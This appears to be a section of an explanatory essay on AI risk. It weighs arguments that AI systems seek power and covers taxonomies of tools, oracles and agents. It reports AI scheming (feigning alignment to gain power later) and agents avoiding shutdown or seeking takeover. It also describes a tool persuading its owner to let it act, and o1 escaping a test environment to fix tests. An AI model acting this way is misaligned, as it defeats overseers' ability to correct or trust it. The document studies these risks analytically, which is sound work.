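The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defended two separate theses. His orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence doesn't determine goals, so a highly intelligent agent could want almost anything. Gallow's examples in *Instrumental Divergence* are AI systems that want only to make paperclips or to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. The thesis is a collection of existence claims: for almost any goal, some possible intelligent agent has it. Like Yudkowsky's trillion-bit argument, it doesn't establish how common any goal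 is. Gallow notes that a system trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to have any other particular goal.

In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argues that achieving some subgoals would improve an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those subgoals. A wide range of goals need not be most goals, but later writers often state the thesis more strongly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) presents it as the claim that some subgoals are useful for "almost any final goal".

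Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

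Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the second. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but doesn't try to earn it, because trying would take too much time. The third claim is stronger than the second. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states, which may seek power without destroying every competitor.

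### The theorem about optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the claim a mathematical form. They use Markov decision processes, which are simple models of an agent that acts step by step. Such a model has four parts:

- a finite set of states that the agent can be in;
- a set of actions;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and the action;
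- a reward for each state, which is a number *R*(*s*) for state *s*.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. If it takes the agent through states *s*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on, its value is *R*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) + *γR*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*R*(*s*<sub>2</sub>) + …, averaged over any chance events. The discount rate *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every starting state.

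Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They treat each reward function, meaning each way of assigning rewards to states, as a possible goal, and they average over a probability distribution of reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the value of the best policy from state *s*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

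Suppose a robot can take one of two actions. With action A, it lets its operators switch it off permanently (outcome *a*). With action B, it enters a corridor, from which it can go into either of two rooms and stay there (outcomes *b* and *c*). The robot maximizes its average reward over the long run, so its brief time in the corridor doesn't matter. We don't know its goal, so we assume the rewards for *a*, *b* and *c* are independent and identically distributed, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

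Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward. Action A is optimal only if *a* has it, so A is optimal with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. B also leads to more power. Being switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the corridor has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If the corridor led to nine rooms, B would be optimal with probability 9/10.

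The theorems don't need rewards of this kind. They compare each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to the states in a different order. For example, there are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the robot's three outcomes. The 3 goes to *a* in two of them and to *b* or *c* in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this count for cases where the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, as *b* and *c* include a copy of *a* if one swaps the labels *a* and *b*. Under some further conditions, at least as many permutations of every reward function favour the action with more options as favour the other.

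The result covers many models in which an agent can be shut down or destroyed. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost enters a single "game over" state, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of others. Under most reward functions, an agent therefore does better by staying alive, even though most of these functions are nothing like the game's own scoring.

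Seeking power in this sense is not always optimal. In another of their examples, one route keeps three final outcomes open, and the other leads more directly to two of the same three. With rewards like the robot's, the first route has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But it is optimal only when the second route can't reach the best outcome, which has probability 1/3. Otherwise, the second route is better because it reaches the best outcome sooner.

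### Changing the measure

The figure of 2/3 comes from a measure that treats the three outcomes alike. Suppose the designers try to make being switched off attractive, so that the reward for *a* is spread evenly between 0 and 2, while the rewards for the rooms stay between 0 and 1. Half the time, the reward for *a* is above 1, which is higher than the reward for either room. Otherwise, all three rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and *a* has the highest reward a third of the time. Action A is therefore optimal with probability 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3, which exactly reverses the result.

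This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the new distribution has three permutations, one for each outcome that could get the wider range, and two of them favour B. But only one of the three describes the robot that the designers built. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, since AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

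The answer also depends on how one divides the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. In the robot's case, if being switched off offered a choice of three dreams, there would be five outcomes, and A would be optimal with probability 3/5.

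A sophisticated agent might regard the three dreams as practically the same and value them equally, which would bring the probability back down to 1/3. Thorstad replies that in that case the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do. Likewise, if the robot valued the rooms equally, B would be optimal only half the time.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to assume as little as possible about an agent's goals. He allows any measure that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of preferences, and gives no weight to agents indifferent between all outcomes. Under every such measure, an agent is more likely to choose an option that lets it do everything the alternative would, and more. Survival roughly fits this description, because a living agent can usually do nothing and so bring about what would happen if it were dead.

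However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and the result can then depend on the measure even if the measure treats all outcomes alike. Suppose there are three outcomes and two options. With the first option, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. With the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving each of the others at 1/5. The table shows how well two kinds of agent can expect to do, where 1 is the best possible result and 0 the worst.

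| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: likes two of the three outcomes | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please: likes only one of them | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent is more likely to choose the first option if nearly all agents are easy to please, and the second if nearly all are hard to please. Tarsney generalizes this example to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which of two situations an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

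Gallow uses another measure and finds less convergence. He treats an outcome as a complete way the world could be, including what the agent did to bring it about. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might therefore dislike taking time off to seize resources. He assumes that the agent's desires about different outcomes are independent, with the same average and a symmetric spread around it. In a single choice between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them means survival.

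If the agent has three or more actions to choose from, then under a slightly stronger assumption about the measure, it is biased towards actions whose results are more certain. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the probabilities of choosing each of three actions are 38%, 33% and 29%. This bias doesn't clearly favour survival, because keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending its life.

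One-off choices are a poor test of Bostrom's thesis, since survival and resources are useful mainly for what an agent can do later. When Gallow considers sequences of choices, he does find a bias towards having more choices later, which is close to what Turner and colleagues proved, though he doesn't think this amounts to a bias towards power in the ordinary sense. He also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

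*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid choosing a measure. It treats the human ability to override an AI system as a disadvantage to the system whatever its goal is, and derives the direction of the resulting incentive from premises about persistence. The paper concedes that direction without magnitude "yields an incentive, not a prediction", since an agent might have some reason to prevent people from overriding it and much stronger reasons not to.

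### From optimal policies to trained systems

The theorem of Turner and colleagues applies to optimal policies, and they caution that learned policies are rarely optimal. An example in their appendix shows how much this can matter. An agent can go left, to two possible outcomes, or right, to three. Two of the outcomes on the right are practically impossible to find by trial and error, because each requires one particular action out of 10 to the power 10<sup>10</sup>. If the rewards are independent and identically distributed, an optimal agent goes right with probability 3/5, but an agent that has found only the other three outcomes goes left with probability 2/3.

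In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to retargetable decision-makers. A decision-maker is retargetable, roughly, if changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. It needn't be optimal or even sensible. The tendency comes from the number of outcomes, not from how intelligent the robot is. Even a robot that always chose the worst of its three outcomes would end up in one of the rooms for two-thirds of possible goals, because each outcome is equally likely to be the worst.

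This result covers many more decision-makers, but it still averages over goals. In an online discussion of the theorem, Elstner accepted that Turner's work is about selecting from an ensemble of agents and doesn't prove that any individual agent will probably seek power. Elstner thought work by Victoria Krakovna came closer to proving this. In 2023 she and János Kramár considered all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that an agent with a goal from this set would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This approach uses training to exclude some goals, but it still needs weights for the rest.

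Thorstad doubts that counting permutations can supply these weights. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, for example. If blackmail, murder and other crimes were added to his options, most permutations of his values would favour a crime. This doesn't make him any more likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't give him a random permutation of values. An AI system trained on reasonably good data could likewise have reliably acceptable goals, even if unacceptable ones are far more numerous.

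Experiments on trained systems are more direct evidence about the weights, but they support different conclusions. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2023 finding that language models trained to maximize the reward in a game took the most power-seeking actions.

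Thorstad replies that many such examples depend on very simple systems, and that language models understand human values much better than those systems do. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused. GPT-4o could evidently recognise what was wrong with the plan when asked about it. But a model's answer about what it would do is weak evidence of what it would do when it has tools and a long task, and nobody asks about its plan.

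### Counting schemers

A 2023 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out a similar argument about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims in order to gain power later. A model that wants to do what its developers reward will score well in training, and so will a schemer, which behaves well because it expects this to serve some other goal later. A schemer's ultimate goal can be almost anything, but the other model's goal has to match the training fairly closely. So there are "more" schemers that score well, which might make training more likely to produce one.

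A strict version of the argument gives every possible goal equal weight. Carlsmith preferred a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so that outcome deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid producing one.

Even the counting is a problem for the strict version of the claim. Giving each mind a different favourite number, as Yampolskiy does, produces infinitely many schemers but also infinitely many honest models. To call one group larger, we need a measure, and the relevant one is how likely training is to produce each kind of model.

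Belrose and Pope object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. Suppose a network has to answer yes or no for 1,024 possible inputs and trains on 1,000 of them. There are 2<sup>24</sup>, or about 16.8 million, ways to answer the other 24, and every one is consistent with the training data. Only one gets all 24 right, and most get about half right. Someone who weighted them all equally would expect the network to do no better than guessing on new inputs, yet trained networks often do much better.

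The count is misleading because training strongly favours some of the functions that fit the data over others. Belrose and Pope also reject the assumption that we should give all possible goals equal probability just because we don't know which one a system will have, and they doubt that AI systems have fundamental goals separate from their behaviour. Turner has since become a critic of counting arguments himself.

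One answer is that networks generalize well today partly because researchers worked hard to find methods that prevent overfitting, which is fitting the training data at the expense of new cases. Researchers have no comparable record of success against scheming. Another answer is that tests for overfitting usually use new inputs that resemble the training data. A schemer would pass such tests just as an honest model would, because it would behave differently only once it had a real opportunity to gain power.

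*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of the argument. If we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, then "absent any strong reason to expect Ys", we are much more likely to get an X. Most of the disagreement is about whether training gives us such a reason. Belrose and Pope's comparison shows that training can overwhelmingly favour a tiny share of the possibilities, so a bare count is very weak evidence that a system will scheme. But it doesn't show that training favours honest models, because a preference for simple functions might also favour schemers.

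Researchers could get a more useful measure by running one training procedure many times, with different random starting points and small changes to the data, and finding what share of the resulting models scheme. "Most models from this procedure don't scheme" would then have a definite meaning. The claim would apply only to that procedure, and the researchers would need a way to detect models that scheme while trying to look honest.

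### Carlsmith's narrower class

In an earlier report, from 2021, Carlsmith made a different argument, about a narrower class of systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
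- Strategic awareness: those models represent reasonably accurately what they could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people and their surroundings.

A chess program plans, but it has no model of anything beyond the board. A language model that can explain how coups succeed may have a lot of strategic knowledge without carrying out any plans. Tarsney points out that language models aren't particularly agentic by themselves but can be part of larger systems that are. Whether a model belongs to Carlsmith's class can therefore depend on its harness.

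As Thorstad summarizes it, Carlsmith's argument has six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
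5. This will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

The fourth premise is about "some" systems, not "most", so it doesn't need a measure over all possible minds or goals. The risk can be serious even if most systems wouldn't seek power. Tarsney says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will show power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry about. The third premise does raise the question of how to weight different systems, but only among designs that developers might realistically try and be willing to deploy. Evidence from actual training is much more relevant to these designs than to possible minds in general.

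The step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit is also more plausible for the narrower class. Extra resources might help a spam filter catch more spam, but the filter can't detect this or act on it. A system with strategic awareness can detect it, and one that also plans can act on it.

A system's capability, planning and awareness don't determine what it wants, so Carlsmith has to add that some systems in the class will be misaligned. Thorstad objects that misalignment can be trivial. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't need to take over the world. The argument requires systems that give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or whose other goals can outweigh it.

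An agent can also seek power without disempowering anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each of them could get any pizza, so each has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they had no formal account of when agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others.

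How much we can predict from convergence also depends on the opportunities a system has. Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and an agent that maximizes expected utility will never prefer another situation to it. An agent with a good chance of getting close to absolute power may make large sacrifices and take large risks to do so, unless it already expects to do nearly as well without that power. If AI systems instead have many rivals, as even the most powerful people do now, seeking power may be dangerous and may mean sacrificing other goals. We can then infer much less about what they will do from the fact that power is useful for many goals. Carlsmith's definition specifies what the systems are like, but not which of these situations they will be in.

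## Dividing AI into tools, oracles and agents

Carlsmith's definition picks out systems that might be dangerous. Other writers have tried to define a class of safe systems, so that developers could build very capable AI within that class. This approach requires an argument that systems in the class are safe and a reason to expect them to remain in it.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, did not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, the AI safety organization where Yudkowsky worked. One of his objections was that the institute assumed any highly advanced AI would be an agent trying to maximize some quantity. He pointed out that Google Maps works differently. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes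 the route can change the settings or ignore the advice, and nothing in how the program works would lead it to trick anyone into following it.

He defined tools and agents by their instructions:

1. Both calculate which action A would maximize a parameter P, given a set of data D.
2. A tool then explains the calculation to the user, including A's likely effects and other actions that score well. An agent carries out A.

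Programmers can choose the tool version of step 2 whenever step 1 is a separate part of the program. Karnofsky thought step 1 was separate in nearly all software. IBM's Watson, for example, gave spoken answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also just list its best candidates with a score for each. Karnofsky expected that highly advanced AI could also run as a tool, and that it would then be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent.

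Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles, the question-answering systems that people at the institute sometimes discussed. They imagined an oracle either as a hostile agent locked in a box or as an agent carefully designed to want to give helpful answers. A tool would have no wants, so nobody would need to contain it or make sure it wanted the right things.

He also answered some objections in advance. If a tool needed more data, it could make simple approved queries, such as Google searches, and otherwise only recommend what data people should collect. If programmers used a tool to improve its own code, they could stop the process after a set number of rounds and end up with a new tool. Some people told him that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that such reckless developers wouldn't use a theory of safe goals either, so the way to stop them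 was through security measures.

This last reply accepts that it may be hard to keep people building only systems in this class. If one programmer can turn an agent into a tool by replacing step 2, another can turn it back.

### Is the explanation itself safe?

Karnofsky quotes an earlier argument by Yudkowsky that even a system that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide what to learn and which of countless possible answers to give. Karnofsky finds this vague. A route planner also needs a criterion for choosing among routes, but this doesn't give it goals about anything else.

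The explaining step causes more trouble. Google Maps can show an entire route on a screen, but a plan for curing a disease might run to thousands of pages, so the program would have to choose what to tell the user. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern repeats Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary might leave out the drawback people care about most, or make the plan look as attractive as possible. If developers train the program on whether users accept its plans, it may learn to be persuasive even though nobody told it to deceive.

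One commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* said that getting the mathematics right isn't much easier for a "tool", even though the word sounds safer in English, but didn't deny that tools might be somewhat safer. Another observed that people who follow a big, complicated plan without understanding it could unknowingly help an AI system take over the world.

*Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool could recommend that it be used as an agent. If its owner asks for the best plan that uses only the owner's resources, those resources include the AI system itself. The system may be better at the job than anything else the owner has, so the best plan may be to let it act. It would still be a tool while it displayed this plan, and would become an agent once the owner agreed.

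People do much the same with ordinary software. A system administrator commenting on Karnofsky's post described writing programs that answer a question, then letting them act with as little human input as possible once they answer reliably.

### Bostrom's four types

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered four types of highly intelligent system, each with its own case for being safe:

| Type | What it does | Why it might be safe | Main worry |
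|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | People can confine it and limit its output, even to "yes" or "no" | It may manipulate people, or give its owner too much power |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | It can preview the results, and people can review its work in stages | It may carry out a command in a way nobody intended |
| Sovereign | Acts indefinitely in pursuit of broad, long-term goals | If its goals are good, later operators can't easily misuse it | Its designers may have only one chance to get the goals right |
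| Tool | Works like ordinary software that nobody designed to pursue goals | It has no will of its own | A powerful search may find a harmful solution that meets its criterion |

An oracle's answers are sometimes easy to check. If it gives the factors of a large number, for instance, people only have to multiply them. But Gwern lists several problems that Bostrom saw with oracles. As an oracle learns more about the world, its understanding of "staying inside the box" may change. It might also steer people towards easy questions, or simplify the world to make it easier to predict.

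These four types can overlap because oracles, genies and sovereigns differ in what people ask them to do, while tools differ from the rest in how people design them. A chess program that recommends moves is an oracle because it answers questions, and also a tool because nobody designed it to pursue goals in the world. Bostrom also thought oracles, genies and sovereigns differed less in the power they could unlock than in how people might control them. An oracle might, for example, tell its owner how to build a genie.

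### Gwern's case that tools turn into agents

Gwern gives an economic reason and a technical one for expecting agents to replace tools. The economic reason is that human approval takes time, so the owner of a tool gains more by turning it into an agent as the tool improves. Suppose an analyst needs nine hours to prepare a decision and a manager needs one hour to approve it. Skipping the approval would save 10% of the time. If an AI system then cuts the analyst's nine hours to six minutes, approval takes up 60 of the 66 minutes, and skipping it would make the process eleven times as fast.

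Human reviewers can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. According to Gwern, human players once contributed a lot by choosing among the programs' suggestions, but from around 2007 human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided the games.

Chess and high-speed trading, another of his examples, give quick, clear feedback. The pressure may be weaker where mistakes are serious and take years to show up, as when a regulator approves a drug. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may delay the change, but he expects the pressure to continue.

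The technical reason is that systems learn more by choosing what to do. AlphaGo, for example, went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Even choosing which questions to ask can help a great deal. Suppose 1,000 points lie along a line, red up to some unknown place and blue after it. A system that can ask for the colour of any point needs at most ten questions to find exactly where the colour changes, because each answer can halve the remaining possibilities. With randomly chosen points, it would usually need hundreds.

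Gwern adds that an agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool if it can learn when not to act. However, this compares only the best performance each could achieve. A hospital might still prefer a system that can't change prescriptions, because that rules out some mistakes.

In the technical argument, Gwern also defines action very broadly, counting choices about which parts of an input to attend to, how long to compute and which examples to train on. By that standard, a transformer that only sorts photographs has some of the properties of an agent, but Karnofsky's safety claim was about systems that act in the world. The technical argument gives developers a reason to let systems make choices while they learn, but the reason to let the finished product act comes mainly from the economic argument.

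*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of a test environment to fix broken tests. o1 could already run commands in that test, so the example is better evidence that agents take unexpected steps than that tools turn into agents.

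### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that advanced AI need not be an agent. Drexler expects a growing range of AI services that together could do almost any task, including developing new services. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) summarizes each service as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for example, might contain a vast amount of knowledge about the world, but its task would end once it had translated the text.

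In Drexler's view, agents are one kind of AI product, and progress doesn't depend on them. He expects AI research to speed up as people automate more of its tasks. For example, one service might prepare training data while another tests the resulting model, with no system rewriting itself. Many earlier writers instead imagined a single agent that repeatedly improves itself.

Drexler agrees with Gwern that people will automate a great deal, but he sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. A trading firm can't have a person approve trades that take milliseconds, but it can spend a week deciding which markets to enter. Drexler also separates learning from competence. A system may learn by trial and error during development and then provide a fixed service, so Gwern's technical argument doesn't imply that the service must be an agent.

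Drexler argues that people with access to good services would have less reason to want a general agent. He doesn't claim that everybody will stick to services. He warns that services could help people build dangerous agents, and that we need to learn more about how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging.

Language models fit his account only partly. A single model can translate, summarize and write code, and companies sell access to it for each of these tasks, much as he expected. But the model itself isn't limited to any of them. Its instructions and harness largely set the limits, and these are much easier to change than a system that can only translate.

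### One language model in three settings

Suppose someone who wants to spend less on electricity uses the same language model in three ways, without changing its parameters. First, they ask which kind of contract usually suits a small household, and the model answers from what it learned in training. Next, the harness lets the model search the web, so it writes a query, reads the results and recommends a supplier. Finally, the harness gives the model a goal, "keep my electricity bill as low as possible", and access to the person's email and accounts. The harness then runs the model in a loop, carrying out each action the model chooses and returning the result.

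| Author | Answers from memory | Searches, then answers | Acts in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Tool | Tool, if it makes only approved queries | Agent |
| Bostrom | Oracle, perhaps also a tool | Oracle, perhaps also a tool | Genie or sovereign, depending on the mandate |
| Gwern | Tool, with some agent-like parts | Partly an agent, because it chooses what to look up | Agent |
| Drexler | Service | Service | Service if the task is bounded, otherwise a more open-ended agent |

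Karnofsky's definition is awkward to apply to the network itself, which has no separate steps for calculating and executing. Its recommendation to change suppliers and its command to make the change are both text. The harness determines whether a person reads that text or a program runs it, so the boundary between tool and agent lies in the harness. If the harness asks the user to approve every action, the system technically remains a tool even when it runs in the loop. But Gwern expects people to check less as they come to trust a system, and a user who approves two hundred actions without reading them provides very little oversight.

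In Bostrom's terms, the system is still an oracle when it uses a search engine. But searching weakens his case that oracles are safe, which relied partly on confinement, because the system now sends out queries and reads text written by strangers. If the system runs in the loop, the command "switch me to the cheapest supplier" would make it a genie. An open-ended instruction to keep the bill low would make it more like a sovereign, though in a very small domain.

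Drexler draws the line between bounded and open-ended tasks, so a system that acts can still be a service. Switching suppliers once, by Friday, for a fee of no more than £20 is a bounded task. Keeping the bill low is open-ended, and a system could keep working on it for years.

### Badly defined or easy to leave

A class is badly defined if people who know all the relevant facts about a system can still disagree about whether it belongs. Bostrom's class of tools has this problem with chatbots, because it isn't clear whether training a chatbot to give answers that people prefer counts as designing it to pursue goals.

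Other classes are well defined, but systems can easily leave them. For example, an engineer can check whether a system's harness shows the model's text to a person and never runs it, but a programmer can change that by adding a few lines of code. A sharper definition wouldn't prevent this. Keeping systems in such a class requires some control over who can change the harness, and if a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone who downloads them can build a new harness.

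Where one draws the system's boundary also matters. Gwern points out that when many drivers follow the routes Google Maps suggests, they change the traffic it is predicting. If each driver takes the route that looks quickest, everyone may end up with a slower journey. The app only displays routes, so it is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, but the app and its drivers together have large effects on a city.

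### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system in which the model itself is designed to be non-agentic. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions.

The Scientist AI proposal analyses agency in terms of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the means a system has of affecting the world. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no persistent goals and very limited affordances. It would give probabilities instead of taking actions, and its training would reward it for matching the evidence, not for what happened after it answered. It would also learn to explain what people write instead of imitating it. If a web page claims that the Earth is flat,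 Scientist AI should consider why somebody would write that, while an imitator would learn to write similar sentences. An ordinary chatbot wouldn't qualify as Scientist AI, even when it only answers from memory, because its developers trained it to imitate and please people.

The system would also combine the predictions of several theories. Suppose it gives 90% probability to a theory on which an experiment has a 1% chance of causing harm, and 10% to a theory on which the chance is 80%. Its estimate of the chance of harm is (0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.8), or about 9%. A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate 1%. Bengio and colleagues want to use such estimates as a guardrail for AI agents, blocking any action whose probability of harm is above a threshold.

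One objection is that someone could still easily build an agent around a Scientist AI. A program could repeatedly ask it which available action would be most likely to achieve some goal, then carry out each answer. Training can keep goals out of the model, but someone could still put one in the program that queries it. Even a Scientist AI used as a guardrail would be part of a larger system that acts.

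Predictions can also change the world without anyone intending it. If a trusted system says that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. A commenter on Karnofsky's post worried that a powerful oracle would favour self-fulfilling prophecies because they make it more accurate. Bengio and colleagues' training method would remove that incentive, but the bank's customers could still panic. The system could instead predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer, though that prediction would be less useful to people about to act on it.

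Scientist AI is a more careful attempt to define a non-agentic class, but a network with limited computing power can only approximate the ideal probabilities, and nobody has shown that its errors would be harmless. Companies might also still prefer to build agents. If Gwern is right, systems that run their own experiments will learn faster than one that leaves experiments to people, and customers will pay for work that an agent can finish by itself.

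### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, don't draw a single line between agents and everything else. They rate each system from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. These are their levels for three of the four, where the "principal" is whoever directs the system, usually a person or group:

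| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | Can't perform a task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates a single task | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters a set of closely related tasks |
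| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across several different domains |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Balances and sequences many subgoals, which may be hard in themselves | Works across most domains of human thought |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Also generates its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones | Can do every human cognitive task |

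A system's efficacy depends on how much it can change its environment and on what kind of environment that is. In a mediated environment, the system affects the world only through people.

| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use these scales to rate four systems, including Waymo's self-driving car:

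| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The profiles show differences between systems that are all called agents. AlphaGo chooses its own moves but can affect only a game of Go, while Waymo's car moves people through traffic. A regulator could use the ratings to match oversight to the system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough at autonomy level 1, but that systems at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override them.

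A profile can also record gradual change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect memory to increase a model's goal complexity by letting it carry out longer plans. They expect better reasoning to increase both goal complexity and autonomy. Deploying a model in a service with hundreds of millions of users can greatly increase its efficacy. In the electricity example, the model's profile would change as it gained access to search and then to the user's accounts, even though its parameters stayed the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend reassessing each deployment regularly. Their table doesn't isolate the effect of tools, however, because ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are different models.

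Assigning the levels also takes judgement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo's efficacy as 1 because it can't change the rules of Go or affect anything beyond the game. But they also say it has complete mastery of the game, and someone who counted that as comprehensive impact in a simulated environment would rate it 3. They acknowledge that researchers still need to develop consistent measurements. So people who use a profile may avoid arguing about whether a system is an agent but still have smaller disagreements about several of its ratings.

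Combining impact and environment into one number loses some information. A system with comprehensive control of a simulation gets the same rating, 3, as one with constrained impact in the physical world, though only the second could injure somebody. The four ratings also don't add up to a total amount of agency, because the framework has no rule for weighing them against each other. Waymo, for example, scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality.

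The biggest loss is the kind of safety argument Karnofsky wanted to make. If a system can't execute its own recommendations, we can conclude that it won't carry out a harmful one by itself, however clever it is. An autonomy rating of 2 doesn't support that conclusion. A rule based on ratings also needs thresholds, which can hide differences between systems. If a regulator required a special licence for systems that score at least 4 on both autonomy and efficacy, Waymo's car would need one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools would not, even though Claude can work in many more domains.

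## Why people disagree about whether AGI has arrived

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate generality from 0 to 5, but many people treat it as a single threshold. They call AI past that threshold artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that at least matches people across a very wide range of mental tasks. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, several prominent people said AGI had arrived. Others looked at the same test results and said it hadn't, or that nobody could tell.

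### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

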